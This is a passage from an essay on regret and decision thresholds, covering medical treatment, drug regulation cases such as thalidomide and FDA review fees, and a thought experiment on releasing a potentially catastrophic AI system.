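An expensive drug has a much higher threshold than a cheap one with the same benefits and harms to patients. Effects on other people belong in the calculation too. Needless antibiotics can encourage drug resistance, which raises the threshold, while an untreated patient with tuberculosis can infect others, which lowers it.

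Intuition is a poor substitute for this arithmetic. A doctor who had just seen a bad reaction to a $500 drug would stop giving it, and one who remembered good results with a $50,000 drug would give it to everyone. The dual-processing formula has no separate term for price, though Djulbegovic and colleagues note that B and H can include costs.

Their paper also blames intuition for the overtreatment it is meant to correct. According to its summary, intuition can push the threshold far below the expected utility threshold, which can explain why overtreatment is common in current practice. *Rational decision making in medicine* estimates that more than 30% of American care is inappropriate and wasteful. Doctors who rely on intuition as well as evidence provided that care.

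A better reason for departing from the calculated threshold is that trials often enroll patients who are younger and healthier than the ones doctors see. An older patient with several illnesses may gain less from a drug and suffer more from it. A doctor who waits for a higher probability before treating such a patient may be right, but the reason would be that her estimates of B and H are better rather than that she would regret the harm more.

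### Harm that people see and benefit that they don't

Regret also depends on what people find out. When a regulator approves a harmful drug, doctors can often trace particular patients' injuries to it. If the regulator instead rejects or delays a good drug, some patients die of a disease that would have killed many of them anyway, and few of their families ever learn that a drug could have helped.

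For a regulator, the act is approving the drug and p is the probability that it works. B is the benefit lost by rejecting a good drug, and H is the harm from approving a bad one. Suppose that everyone notices the harm but only a share v of the missed benefit ever comes to light. A regulator who responds only to the losses she hears about has a threshold of

p = H/(H + v·B)

If B is nine times H and v is one-tenth, the threshold rises from 10% to 53%. A commission weight of 10 would have the same effect, but here the rise comes from missing information rather than a stronger feeling about harm from acting, so better information would remove it.

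A well-known case in drug regulation shows how much the visibility of outcomes matters. Around 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide. In countries that had allowed it, about 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. Kelsey became a national hero, but people could see what her caution had achieved only because other countries had released the drug.

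A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to review drugs faster. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues estimated that the faster access was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that patients lost at most about 56,000 to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. By this estimate, the earlier delays had done patients more harm than good. Lopsided regret could explain the delays, but so could a shortage of reviewers, which the fees relieved. The researchers also calculated the life-years from economic gains rather than by counting patients.

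The usual standard of proof gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. In 2019 Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated the chance that would minimize the expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. Their figure for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, was roughly 25%, which implies that the usual standard was far too strict. For prostate cancer it was a little over 1%, which implies that the standard was too lenient.

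A regulator who feared only visible harm would be too strict about both diseases. The mixed result fits better with the mistake of using one threshold for diseases with different stakes. Neither study measured what regulators felt, so drug approval gives good evidence that missed benefits can be large, but only indirect evidence that regret makes regulators neglect them.

The same asymmetry applies when a company withholds an AI system. The people it would have helped don't know who they are, unless a rival releases something similar. Selling the system to a limited group first shows some of the benefits the public is missing, but it may also show some of the harms.

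### Outcomes that leave no one to feel regret

A patient who dies of an untreated clot never regrets the decision not to treat it. Relatives and the doctor may, so a threshold based on felt regret still gives the death some weight. It would give no weight to an outcome that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to regret it.

Suppose that a disaster kills a share s of the population and that each survivor feels regret in proportion to s. Total regret is then

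s·(1 − s)

If each survivor's regret is proportional to the number of deaths, total regret is highest when half the population dies. A disaster that kills 99% causes no more regret than one that kills 1%, and one that kills everyone causes none. If regret matters only as a cost to those who feel it, the loss L from releasing an AI system that kills everyone is therefore zero. The regret G from withholding a safe system remains, because the people who went without it are still alive, so the release threshold G/(G + L) becomes 100%. Felt regret makes decision makers more cautious about ordinary products, but here it would push them toward release.

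This absurd result counts against treating regret as a feeling whose total people should minimize, but not against experienced utility as a whole. In the theory of Kahneman and colleagues, the value of a stretch of life is the sum of its good and bad moments, and a neutral stretch adds nothing. Someone who dies loses all the good moments that would have followed, which is an enormous loss even if no one is left to mourn them and the regret is zero.

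Regret as the threshold models define it can also be calculated when the patient dies, because it is a difference between two utilities. But if regret is proportional to the loss in utility, it gives the same threshold as expected utility.

That leaves anticipated regret as an emotion felt before choosing. Someone deciding whether to risk everybody's life can still feel dread or guilt at the thought of being wrong, and this could make her check the evidence again, as the reminders did in Reb's experiments. But these feelings don't forecast her later regret, because if everyone dies she won't feel any. A doctor can learn from past mistakes how bad a needless death feels and correct her expectations, but nobody can do that for an outcome without survivors. The strength of the feeling therefore gives no guidance about how low the threshold should be.
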